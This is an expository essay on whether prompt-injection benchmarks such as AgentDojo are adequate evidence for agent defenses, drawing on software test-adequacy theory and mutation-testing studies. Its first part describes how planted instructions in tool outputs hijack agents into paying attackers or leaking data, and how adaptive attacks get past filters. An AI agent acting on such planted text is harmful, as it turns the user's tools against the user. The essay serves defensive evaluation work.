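# How to tell whether an agent security benchmark is adequate

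## What a prompt-injection benchmark measures and what a claim about a defense needs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, which let it read email, open files, book travel or move money. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a shared document, so that the agent uses the user's tools for the attacker's ends. A prompt-injection benchmark is a collection of staged attacks. Researchers run an agent through it, with or without a defense, and count how often the attacker succeeds. Developers cite a low count as evidence that their defense works. The strength of that evidence depends on what the benchmark contains and exactly what the developers claim.

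### A bill with instructions in it

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill saved in a text file. The agent calls one tool to open the file, reads the payee and amount, and calls another tool to make the transfer. Suppose an outsider has also added text to the file requesting a transfer to a different account. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the agent may comply. Each tool result goes into the same context as the developer's and user's instructions. Separators mark the parts, but the model processes everything as a single sequence of text, and nothing enforces a lower priority for the text from the file. The agent can't skip the file, because it needs the payment details in it.

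The attack's surface is the place where planted text enters the context. Here it is a tool's output, but it can also be a tool's description or the agent's stored memory. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) spells out the usual trust assumption, that the user and the agent's own software are honest but an adversary may have written anything a tool returns.

The bill task comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues. It simulates four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has a state (balances, inboxes, files), tools that read or change it, and lists of user tasks and attacker's goals. The benchmark pairs every user task with every goal in the same environment. A case is one such pair with a surface and an attack text, and the suite is the set of all cases.

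To set up the bill case, the software looks up which tool calls the user's task requires, finds the places in their outputs that an outsider could plausibly have written, and fills them with text that carries the attacker's goal. An agent that does the task properly will therefore encounter this text. The agent then runs and chooses which tools to call. When it stops, the software runs two pieces of code called success checks. One inspects the agent's answer and the change in the environment's state to determine whether the agent completed the user's task. The other determines whether the attacker's goal came about. Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code rather than a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

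*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also runs each attacker's goal on its own, as if the user had asked for it. This helps in interpreting the results, because an agent that cannot carry out a goal even on request will appear to resist it. One travel goal in the original experiments asked for a hotel booking and an email containing the user's personal data. It succeeded in 0% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o, which often did only one of the two.

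The suite grew from 629 cases in its first release to 949 in version 1.2.1, which is still in use in autumn 2026. *SecOPD* (2026) breaks down the 949 cases by environment. The table's case counts for the first release are products calculated for illustration, and they add up to the published total.

| Environment | User tasks | Goals, first release | Cases, first release | Goals, v1.2.1 | Cases, v1.2.1 |
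|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

The goal counts for the newer version come from Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a port of the benchmark to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The benchmark grew only in Workspace, where eight more goals produced 320 more cases. Some of those goals, which involve bulk data theft, came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), a modified copy whose additions the original project adopted.

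Two other benchmarks appear in many of the same papers. In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) pair each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. Instead of running an environment, they assume that the agent has already called the right tool, give it a prepared response containing the attacker's instruction, and score what it does next. For the 30 instructions that aim to harm the user directly, one harmful tool call counts as a successful attack, while for the 32 that aim to steal data, the agent must both fetch the data and send it off.

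*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more surfaces, with attacks through the user's prompt, tool responses, memory and the developer's prompt. It has 10 scenarios, 50 agent tasks and 400 attack tools. An attack counts as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tool, and a task counts as complete if the agent uses all the tools the task requires. Auditors have since found faults in all three benchmarks.

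### Attack success and utility

For a suite of N cases, let aᵢ be 1 if the attacker's goal comes about in case i and 0 if not, and let uᵢ be 1 if the agent completes the user's task in that case. Then

- attack success rate (ASR) = (a₁ + … + a_N) / N
- utility under attack = (u₁ + … + u_N) / N

Utility without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.

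An agent that refuses every request or crashes on startup has an ASR of zero, and real systems can come close to this. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks, and put a detector for planted instructions in front of GPT-4o. No attack succeeded, but even with no attack present the agent completed only 6.9% of its tasks, compared with 51.7% without the detector. Their defense, the Sanitizer, uses a second model to rewrite each tool result and remove planted instructions. It also had an ASR of zero, and it kept the agent working.

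| System | Benchmark | ASR | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with detector | τ-bench | 0% | 6.9% | 5.7% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| GPT-4o with Sanitizer | τ-bench | 0% | 59.1% | 63.9% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| GPT-4o with detector | AgentDojo | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| GPT-4o with tool filter | AgentDojo | 6.8% | 73.1% | 56.3% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
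| Command-R+, no defense | AgentDojo | 1.0% | 25.4% | 25.1% | Debenedetti and colleagues |

Cohere's Command-R+ had the lowest ASR of the ten models in the original AgentDojo experiments, even though it had no defense. It also completed only a quarter of its tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, presumably because a weak model fails at the attacker's task just as it fails at the user's.

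An agent that works normally until it meets planted text and then gives up can score well on ASR and on utility without attack, yet anyone who can send it an email can stop it. Utility under attack reveals this failure, but it does not give the share of runs that ended safely. Debenedetti and colleagues define it as success at the user's task without adversarial side effects, but *SecOPD* describes the measures as not mutually exclusive, and an agent can pay the user's bill and also send money to the attacker in the same run. The share of runs in which both the user's task and the attack succeed is at least ASR + utility under attack − 1. Bhagwatkar and colleagues published a revised AgentDojo in which undefended GPT-4o reached 84.8% utility under attack and 59.7% ASR on the Slack tasks. As an illustration, the bound then implies that both succeeded in at least 44% of runs.

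Zhang and colleagues combined security and usefulness into one score by multiplying utility without attack by (1 − ASR). This score does penalize useless agents. Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average ASR in their tests, 19%, but scores zero because it completed no tasks. The top score went to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed every task, even though 56% of the attacks on it succeeded. An agent that completes every task but falls to half the attacks would score the same as one that completes half its tasks and resists every attack. Someone who wants an agent to handle payments would care which of the two they got, so it seems better to report utility and ASR separately.

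ASR also changes with the counting rule. Zhan and colleagues' main figure leaves out runs whose output is invalid. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tries seven attack texts on each of 130 AgentDojo pairs and counts a pair as lost if any of them works, which can only raise the rate compared with using one text. Repeating an attack has a similar effect, since a model may respond differently to the same input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five attacker's goals. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 in a row would almost never all fail. So the chances must differ a great deal from case to case, and in some cases the agent resists nearly every time. An average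 over the suite hides this variation, as well as differences in severity, such as that between a stray email and a stolen cloud drive.

### Three claims of different strength

"The defense works" can mean at least three things.

The narrowest claim is that the defense stops the tested cases, with the same agent, tasks, goals, texts and number of attempts. A benchmark run can show whether this is true almost by itself, if the success checks are right and the number of attempts matches the claim.

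More often, developers want to say that the defense stops a kind of attack, such as instructions in tool outputs that aim at an unauthorized payment. The benchmark's cases are then a sample of that kind, so it matters how they were chosen. Debenedetti and colleagues ran four attack texts against undefended GPT-4o. Three had success rates between 3.7% and 5.7%, and the fourth reached 57.7%. If they had used only the weakest text, the undefended agent would have appeared to resist 96% of attacks.

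The mix of tasks affects a defense's score just as much. The tool filter in the table has the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted. It does well on AgentDojo because many user tasks only read data, while the attacker's goals require writing or sending something. In 17% of the original cases, the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack. In the bill example, an agent that may pay the bill already has a tool that can pay an attacker. A hypothetical filter that blocked every attack requiring additional tools, but no others, would have an ASR of at most 17% on AgentDojo. The same filter's ASR could reach 100% on a suite made up of payments like this one.

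The strongest claim is that the defense resists an attacker who watches how the defended agent behaves and revises the attack text accordingly. Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that a fixed set of attacks could not test this, and built AgentDojo so that others could add new ones. Many users of the benchmark nonetheless run the attack text it came with, which Ma and colleagues say measures robustness only to a "frozen" attack. In their experiments, the filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but an automated attacker that learned only whether each attempt had succeeded got through in 28.0% of cases. Another defense, Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make, remained effective. Anyone claiming that a defense resists adaptive attackers has to specify what the attacker can see, how many tries they get, and where they can write.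 The claim may also rest on fewer cases than the headline number suggests. *SecPO* (2026), for example, runs the fixed attack on all of AgentDojo's tasks but its adaptive attacks only on a listed selection of pairs.

### Adequacy

Whether a suite is adequate therefore depends on the claim. A suite is adequate for a claim if a defense for which the claim is false would very probably fail the suite. Imagine a defense that only recognizes and deletes the one attack text that comes with AgentDojo. It would pass all 949 cases, so the claim that it stops these cases would be true. The claim that it stops instructions in tool outputs would be false, but nothing in the results would show that. AgentDojo run with one text can therefore be adequate for the modest claim and inadequate for the other two. Adding more user tasks would not help, because the defense doesn't use the task.

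The same test applies to utility, because people claim that a defense both stops attacks and leaves the agent useful. Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. On such benchmarks, a defense can keep its utility score while withholding material that the agent needs for other tasks, such as a configuration file it is supposed to follow. A benchmark without tasks that depend on such material is inadequate for the claim that the defense leaves agents useful in general.

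An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a test suite has tested enough for a stated purpose. Software testing researchers have studied such rules for decades, developing a theory of them and running experiments on whether detecting artificial faults predicts detecting real ones. The evidence for agent benchmarks is newer and more scattered. Some researchers change one test condition and measure how the score changes. Auditors build systems that pass without deserving to, and attackers try again to break defenses that have already passed. Other work counts the distinct attacks in a large collection or traces the history of benchmarks whose scores have neared or reached the maximum.

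## The theory of test adequacy: coverage and mutation

A program that passes a test has given the right answer for one input. That alone proves nothing about the inputs nobody tried. *Lecture 2*, a page of course notes on software testing, uses a small function that should return the smaller of two whole numbers:

```
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b)
        return a;
    return b;
}
```

Suppose a tester runs a function that should return the smaller of two numbers on the pair (1, 2), and it correctly returns 1. A broken version that always returned the first number would pass too. The tester can't try every input either. There are about 18 billion billion pairs of 32-bit integers, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) begins with Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 statement that testing can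 show the presence of bugs "but never their absence".

### The ideal test set

Goodenough and Gerhart were more hopeful. Their *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) proves that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors. The proof requires the adequacy criterion to be reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if a program that passes one test set satisfying it also passes every other such set. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one such set reveals it. If a criterion has both properties, a program that passes one satisfying set has no errors, because it would pass all the others too, and any error would make it fail at least one.

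For the broken version of `min` that always returns `a`, the criterion "test at least one pair" is valid but unreliable, because (1, 2) passes and (2, 1) fails. The criterion "test only (1, 2)" is reliable, because only one test set satisfies it, but it is invalid. According to Zhu and colleagues, every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program, but no computable criterion guarantees both. Goodenough and Gerhart recognized that their theorem is useful only to someone who can show that a test is reliable, and they gave examples in which running every statement or path was not enough. Researchers then mostly turned from ideal criteria to workable approximations.

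### Weyuker's axioms

Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, asked what any sensible criterion must look like and proposed eight axioms.

One of Weyuker's axioms, monotonicity, is that adding tests to an adequate set cannot make it inadequate. If a criterion also required the program to pass all its tests, nobody could adequately test an incorrect program. Given an adequate test set for such a program, we could add an input that exposes the error. The larger set would still be adequate by monotonicity, but the program would fail it, which the criterion forbids. Weyuker therefore treats adequacy as a matter of how well someone has tested the program, whether or not it passed. Similarly, whether AgentDojo is adequate for a claim is a separate question from whether a particular defense passes it.

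The applicability axiom requires every program to have some adequate test set. The common rule "execute every statement" violates it because some programs contain code that no input can reach. No algorithm can identify all such code, so a tester whose tests have reached 80% of a program can't always tell whether to look for more inputs or stop.

Another axiom is that tests adequate for two components separately may be inadequate for the two joined together, because joining them creates new interactions. A further axiom is that tests adequate for a whole program may be inadequate for one of its components. Weyuker's example is a sorting routine inside a larger program that only gives it data already in order. Someone could test the larger program thoroughly without ever making the routine sort anything.

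The two most widely used criteria, statement and branch coverage, satisfy only five of the eight axioms. Mutation testing satisfies all eight once Weyuker drops its requirement that the program pass its tests. Several axioms require only that some example exist, so they are fairly easy to satisfy. A follow-up paper, *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria*, added axioms to exclude more unsuitable criteria. *Analysis and refinement of software test data adequacy properties* (Parrish and Zweben, 1991) found that several of the 11 properties proposed by then depended on one another, and questioned whether they were fundamental.

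### Coverage

A coverage criterion lists items that the tests must exercise. For statement coverage, the items are the program's statements. For branch coverage, they are the possible outcomes of each decision, so every condition must come out both true and false. Suppose a payment program contains the line "if the amount is negative, set it to zero". One test with a negative amount can execute every statement, but it doesn't show what happens to an ordinary payment. Branch coverage would require a second test in which the amount is not negative.

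Path coverage goes further and requires the tests to take every route from the program's entry to its exit, but even that can miss a fault. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 2) take both paths through `min`, yet both tests would still pass if someone changed the function to always return `a`.

Rapps and Weyuker argued in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information* (1985) that looking only at the order in which statements run was inadequate. Their criteria connect each point where a program sets a variable to the points where it uses the value. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Frankl and Weiss generated many test sets for nine small programs. In five of the nine, covering all such uses was more likely to expose an error than branch coverage. But the chance of finding an error clearly depended on the level of this coverage only above 97%. Raising a coverage measure from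 60% to 80% may therefore do very little to improve the chance of finding an error.

Combination coverage, or t-way coverage, measures how thoroughly tests cover the conditions in which a system runs, rather than how much of its code they run. The tester lists the factors that can vary and the values each can take. A suite has t-way coverage if, for any t factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. With k factors of v values each, there are C(k, t) × vᵗ combinations to cover, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of k. Each test covers many combinations, which keeps suites small.

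As an illustration, suppose a payment can be in euros or dollars, from a personal or business account, and immediate or scheduled. Four tests cover all 12 pairs of values:

| Test | Currency | Account | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | euros | personal | immediate |
| 2 | euros | business | scheduled |
| 3 | dollars | personal | scheduled |
| 4 | dollars | business | immediate |

Test 3 would reveal a fault that affects all scheduled dollar payments. The pairwise tests would miss a fault that affects only those from business accounts, but 3-way coverage, which here means testing all eight combinations, would catch it. Pairwise coverage reduces the number of tests more sharply as factors are added. Ten two-valued factors have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair.

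One criterion subsumes another if, for every program, every test set that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Path coverage subsumes branch coverage, which subsumes statement coverage, and 3-way coverage subsumes 2-way. Frankl and Weyuker proved that the stricter criterion does not necessarily find more faults. For example, "include a pair of equal numbers" subsumes "include at least one pair", but a single test with equal numbers will never catch the version of `min` that always returns `a`, while a single random pair will catch it about half the time.

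Zhu later proved that subsumption does imply better fault detection if testers generate tests without regard to the criterion and use it only to decide when to stop. The result doesn't apply when testers write tests to satisfy the criterion, as a benchmark designer does when writing cases to fill gaps in a list.

Coverage also doesn't measure the quality of the success check, which software testers call an oracle. If a tester deletes the line that compares the function's answer with the expected one, coverage stays the same, but the test can no longer catch a wrong answer. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) argues that adequacy is a property of the tests and the check together, and that comparing two coverage criteria makes sense only if both use the same check. The paper calls a check sound if it passes only correct runs, and notes that checks are rarely sound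 in practice, for instance because they examine only part of the output.

### Mutation

Mutation testing measures directly whether tests can detect faults. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) set out the idea behind it. A tester, or more often a tool, makes copies of the program with one small change each, such as a different comparison sign or a deleted statement. These copies are the mutants. The tester runs the suite on each one, and a test kills a mutant if its result differs from the original program's. Here are four mutants of `min`, the first three from *Lecture 2* and the last added for illustration, with a suite consisting of the single pair (1, 2):

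| Mutant | Result on (1, 2) | Outcome | Inputs that would kill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a < b` becomes `a > b` | 2 | killed | any two different numbers |
| always return `b` | 2 | killed | any pair with a smaller than b |
| `a < b` becomes `a <= b` | 1 | equivalent | none |
| always return `a` | 1 | survives | any pair with a larger than b |

The third mutant behaves differently inside the function when the two numbers are equal, but it returns the same value. No test could kill it, so it is an equivalent mutant and doesn't count against the suite:

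mutation score = killed / (all − equivalent) = 2 / (4 − 1) = 67%

The survivor also shows which test is missing. Adding the pair (2, 1) kills it and raises the score to 100%.

No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, so someone has to examine the surviving mutants by hand. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which equivalent mutants made up 8.8% of all mutants on average. If the tester had failed to recognize the equivalent mutant in this example, the score would have been 50% instead of 67%.

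Redundant mutants, by contrast, inflate the score. *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (Parsai and Demeyer, 2017) defines one mutant as subsuming another if every input that kills the first also kills the second. The second is then redundant. In the table, any pair that kills "always return `b`" also kills the reversed comparison. Without the reversed comparison, the suite with one test has killed one of two mutants, and its score falls from 67% to 50%.

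The effect can be much larger. Parsai and Demeyer's example is a function that multiplies by repeated addition, with special handling when the second number is negative. Two of its eight mutants are equivalent, and any test that kills one particular mutant also kills the other five. A suite that only multiplies 3 by 2, for example, would kill four of the six non-equivalent mutants and score 67%. It would never test the handling of negative numbers, where the hardest mutants are. If the tester kept only the mutant that makes the other five redundant, the score would be zero. Testers of real programs can't try every input to find out which mutants are redundant, so they settle for comparing which of their existing tests kill which mutants.

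In real projects, mutation scores and coverage can point in opposite directions. Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the tests for code that verifies transactions in two cryptocurrency projects:

| Project | Statement coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Core | 98.7% | 75.85% |
| Algorand | 90% | 99.7% |

They also studied 45 Java projects, where files with higher coverage tended to have higher mutation scores (a correlation of 0.76). When they counted only the lines that tests executed, the correlation fell to 0.15. So coverage was a poor guide to how well the tests checked the code they ran. They also inspected by hand 26 files with more than 80% coverage where the tests killed less than 20% of the mutants. The tests for 19 of these files lacked checks that would have caught the faults. The other seven were false alarms, such as mutants that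 changed only the wording of a log message.

### What a high score supports

A score of 100% means the suite detects every planted fault that can be detected. Mutation testers make two assumptions to draw conclusions about the program from this score.

The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write programs that are close to correct. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) states it formally. Let P be the program under test and Φ the set of programs close to it. Then either P or some member of Φ is correct. Suppose that P passes all its tests, and that the tests kill every member of Φ that isn't equivalent to P. If Φ contained a correct program Q that behaved differently from P, the two would give different results on at least one test. But both give the right answer on every test, Q because it is correct and P because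 it passed. So no such Q exists, and P is correct. If the hypothesis is false, the argument rules out only the alternatives in Φ, a weaker conclusion that Zhu and colleagues call local correctness. Budd and colleagues conclude that the program is either correct or "pathological", meaning that no competent programmer who understood the task would have written it.

Φ is usually far too large to test, since it includes programs with many changes at once. Testers therefore use only mutants with one simple change and rely on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests good enough to catch simple faults will usually catch complex ones too. DeMillo and colleagues claimed this only for "many cases". Budd and colleagues treated it as an open question and proved it for some very restricted kinds of program, including decision tables, which list the actions to take under each combination of conditions.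 The proof required, among other things, that no two rules in a table lead to the same set of actions. Without that requirement, coupling can fail even for a program with 16 possible inputs. Budd and colleagues found a table with four yes-or-no conditions for which eight tests kill every mutant but fail to distinguish the table from another that treats a ninth input differently. How often coupling holds for real faults has to be determined by experiment.

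### When someone is looking for the fault

Test adequacy theory was developed for accidental faults. A programmer who types the wrong comparison sign doesn't deliberately put it where the tests are weakest, and users run into the fault by chance. An attacker, however, searches for faults the tests missed and exploits them on purpose.

One standard model, which Zhu and colleagues set out, shows how much this matters. Divide the possible inputs into k groups. Let pᵢ be the chance that a random input falls in group i, and θᵢ the share of inputs in that group on which the program fails. The overall failure rate is then

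θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_kθ_k

Suppose there are 100 equally common groups of inputs, and the program fails on 90% of the inputs in one group and never in the others. Ordinary users see a failure rate of 0.9%. An attacker who discovers the weak group will send only inputs from it, in effect choosing the values of pᵢ, and see a failure rate of 90%. A suite that samples inputs as ordinary users would send them can estimate the first rate but is little help to a defender in estimating the second.

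Weyuker had already argued, for other reasons, that adequacy should not depend on expected use. Suppose a company tests a text formatter only on the features that secretaries need, and then its programmers start using it. The programmers have a right to expect that someone tested the other features too. Weyuker points out that people find uses for features nobody was expected to use, and the argument is stronger when some of those people are hostile.

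The competent programmer hypothesis is harder to apply to agent defenses. It is an assumption about developers, so the presence of an attacker doesn't refute it, but it requires a correct program close to the one under test. That is plausible for `min`. For a model trained to recognize planted instructions, nobody knows whether a small change would produce a version that always works. Some defenses are also based on a flawed idea. The imaginary defense that deletes only AgentDojo's own attack text may have flawless code, but no small correction would make it stop injections in general. Planting small faults in it would test whether a suite detects coding mistakes, not whether it detects the flawed idea.

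Coupling is less reassuring for security because it is a claim about what usually happens. Tests that kill simple mutants might also detect 95% of complex faults, which would help a developer who wants fewer bug reports, but an attacker needs only one of the remaining 5%. A mutation score has the same limitation because it gives every mutant equal weight, even though some faults are more useful to an attacker than others.

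A surviving mutant, by contrast, is as informative as before. It is a specific faulty system that the suite failed to distinguish from the original, regardless of how the fault arose or whether anyone intends to exploit it. Low scores are therefore still good evidence that a suite is inadequate, but high scores are weaker evidence of adequacy than they are for ordinary software. Local correctness also still holds if the success checks work, because an attacker can't use a listed fault that the tests have ruled out. The axiom about joining components holds too. Testing a filter and a model separately doesn't show how they behave together, and an attacker can look for faults in the interaction.

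Monotonicity needs more care with agent benchmarks because ASR is an average. In ordinary software testing, a single failed test shows a fault, and additional passes can't hide it. But suppose a defense stops none of the attacks in 50 payment cases and all of those in 50 other cases, for an ASR of 50%. Adding 900 cases in which it stops every attack would lower its ASR to 5%. A developer who accepts anything below 10% would reject the defense on the small suite and approve it on the large one, although the large suite contains every case that exposed the problem. Reporting the payment cases separately would still show an ASR of 100% for them.

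## Experiments on whether artificial faults stand in for real ones

Nobody knows all the faults in a real program, so researchers can't directly measure what share of them a test suite would catch. Instead, they collect faults that programmers have already found and fixed, put them back one at a time, and check whether the suites that detect them are also good at killing mutants. The results look contradictory, partly because the experiments measure different things. Some test whether suites with higher mutation scores catch more real faults. Others test whether a particular mutant would have led a tester to a particular fault, which can be true even if mutation scores predict very little about how many real faults a suite catches.

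### A program from the European Space Agency

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005), Andrews, Briand and Labiche studied Space, a C program of about 5,900 lines developed at the European Space Agency. It came with 38 real faults, most of them corrected during testing and use. They made mutants by changing constants, swapping operators, negating conditions and deleting statements. This produced more than 11,000 mutants, so they ran only every tenth one. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each from a large pool. On average, a suite killed 75% of the mutants and detected 77% of the real faults.

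That is a remarkably close match, but it is a match between averages. It doesn't show that the suites that killed more mutants were the ones that caught more faults. Namin and Kakarla later studied the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the two, as Just, Jalali and colleagues report in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*

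Andrews and colleagues also tested seven smaller programs in which ten people had planted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. These faults were much harder to detect than mutants. In a program called Replace, the average suite killed 93% of the mutants but caught only 67% of the planted faults. Across the seven programs, the average gap was 22 percentage points. One reason is that the people who assembled the programs had discarded about 38% of the candidate faults because 350 or more tests detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. A suite's detection rate therefore depends heavily on who chose the faults and how, even when experienced people try to make the faults realistic.

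### 357 faults from five Java programs

Just and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2014. They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs, 321,000 lines in total, for changes that programmers had marked as bug fixes. They kept 357 of the 1,179 candidates, the faults they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated edits.

Each fault had two test suites. The earlier one missed the fault, and the later one, which differed by a single new or strengthened test, caught it. If mutants are good substitutes for real faults, the later suite should also kill at least one mutant that the earlier suite missed. This happened for 73% of the faults.

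Coverage explains part of this result. A test that runs new code will probably kill some mutants there, whatever its author wrote it for. The researchers had 480 pairs of suites, because some faults had several tests that exposed them:

| Effect of the new test on statement coverage | Pairs | Pairs in which the mutation score rose | Additional mutants killed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | 222 | 94% | 28 |
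| Unchanged | 258 | 59% | 2 |

When coverage stays the same, a test that catches a real fault typically kills only a couple of extra mutants, and often none. The whole experiment used 230,000 mutants, so two more would hardly change the overall percentage.

The researchers then manually examined the 95 faults that had no matching mutant. For 25, a stronger version of an existing type of mutation would have worked, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type. Seven more needed a new type of mutation. For the remaining 63, about 17% of all the faults, they could find no suitable type. In 37 of these, the programmer had used an incorrect algorithm that had to be modified or rewritten. In seven others, the program contained code that should not have been there. Mutation tools make small changes to existing code, so they are unlikely to add a mistaken special case.

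Some of the 63 faults were only one line long. One program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. This works in ordinary arithmetic, but a computer can get zero from two nonzero numbers if it can't represent their true product. The corrected line checks each number separately. A small random change to that line will break it in a different, more obvious way.

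Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. For 194 faults, some suites caught the fault and others missed it. For 182 of those faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. They did not remove equivalent mutants because they were comparing suites, not interpreting absolute scores. Their results support using mutation scores to rank suites but don't imply that a suite with a score of 80% will catch 80% of real faults.

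### Mutants in code review at Google

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google uses mutants without calculating a score. When a programmer submits a change for review, the software makes at most one mutant per changed line, and only on lines that the tests already run. The programmer and the reviewers then see at most seven surviving mutants per file, and can ask for a new test or mark a mutant as not useful.

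The researchers analyzed 14.7 million mutants that this system produced over six years. The more often programmers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote when they changed it again (a rank correlation of 0.9). Files for which programmers saw only coverage results showed no such increase. New mutants were also less likely to survive in files with a longer history of mutants. This was not a randomized trial, since projects chose whether to use the system, but the researchers checked and rejected several other explanations, such as larger code changes.

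In one study, researchers took 1,502 real, high-priority bugs and made almost 400,000 mutants of the lines that the fixes affected. They counted a mutant as coupled to a bug if the tests that accompanied the buggy code missed it but the tests that came with the fix caught it. They found at least one such mutant for 1,043 bugs, or 69%. Existing tests already ran the code, so a coverage report would not have revealed the gap.

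The Google study's design is closer to a tester's real situation than the earlier one. It counted only mutants that also existed in the buggy version, whereas Just and colleagues made their mutants from the corrected program, which nobody has until someone has found the fault. However, the 69% is based on every mutant the tool could make, and programmers normally see at most one per line. This probably makes little difference, because the researchers found that mutants on the same line usually survive or die together. A programmer who saw the right mutant would still have to write a test good enough to expose the bug.

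The failures were similar to those in the Java programs. The researchers inspected 50 of the bugs that had no coupled mutant and could not think of any type of mutation that would have helped with 23 of them. Some of these were mistakes in a specification or protocol. The researchers write that mutation testing can assess whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly "but not whether the correct algorithm is implemented".

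### The problem of suite size

A larger test suite kills more mutants and catches more faults simply because it contains more tests. This can make the two counts correlate even when the mutants are unrelated to the faults.

As an illustration, suppose a program has one real fault and a large number of mutants. Every test has a 5% chance of detecting the fault and, independently, a 5% chance of killing any given mutant. A suite of n tests then detects the fault with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and its expected mutation score is the same:

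| Size of suite | Average mutation score | Share of suites that detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tests | 40% | 40% |
| 50 tests | 92% | 92% |

Among suites with 10 tests, the mutation score does not predict whether a suite detects the fault, and the same is true among suites with 50. But if a researcher mixes equal numbers of both, the suites with high scores detect the fault more than twice as often as those with low scores, and the correlation is about 0.55, entirely because the suites differ in size.

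Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, looked for this effect in 231 of the Java faults and 68 faults from four C programs. When they drew test suites of random sizes, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75, consistent with the earlier results. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20. They concluded that using mutants in place of real faults in experiments can be problematic.

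They also found a likely reason why the mutation score is a poor guide to whether a suite catches a real fault. At least half of the faults closely resembled some mutant, meaning that nearly the same tests detected both. But only about 1% of all mutants even moderately resembled the fault under study. The score counts every mutant, so killing the few relevant ones barely changes it. If a program has 1,000 mutants and only two resemble the real fault, a suite that kills all but those two scores 99.8% and probably misses the fault. A suite that kills only 600, including those two, scores 60% and probably catches it.

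Papadakis and colleagues found that mutants can still be useful. Among suites of equal size, they compared the 10% that had the highest mutation scores with the whole group. The top suites were significantly more likely to detect the fault for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. The average improvement was 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults.

Similar doubts had arisen about coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 suites of 3 to 3,000 tests each from the tests of five Java projects. Coverage correlated moderately to strongly with fault detection when they ignored suite size, but only negligibly to moderately when they held it constant. However, the faults were mutants, so this evidence against coverage depends on the assumption that mutants can replace real faults.

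In the same year, Gopinath and colleagues compared the test suites of 250 Java projects and found that coverage strongly predicted how many mutants a suite killed. Adding suite size to their model did not improve it. The two results are less contradictory than they sound, because this study compared different projects, while the other compared random selections of tests from the same project.

### Whether researchers should hold size constant

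Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve the dispute in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. Between them, the eight authors had worked on three of the four conflicting studies, and Papadakis and colleagues gave them the data from the fourth.

One objection to comparing only test suites of equal size is that it can hide some of the benefit of using mutants. A programmer who wants to kill more mutants will write more tests, and if those tests catch more faults, the mutants helped by making the suite larger. The number of tests is also a rather arbitrary measure, because a programmer can combine ten checks into one test or write each as its own test without changing what the suite detects.

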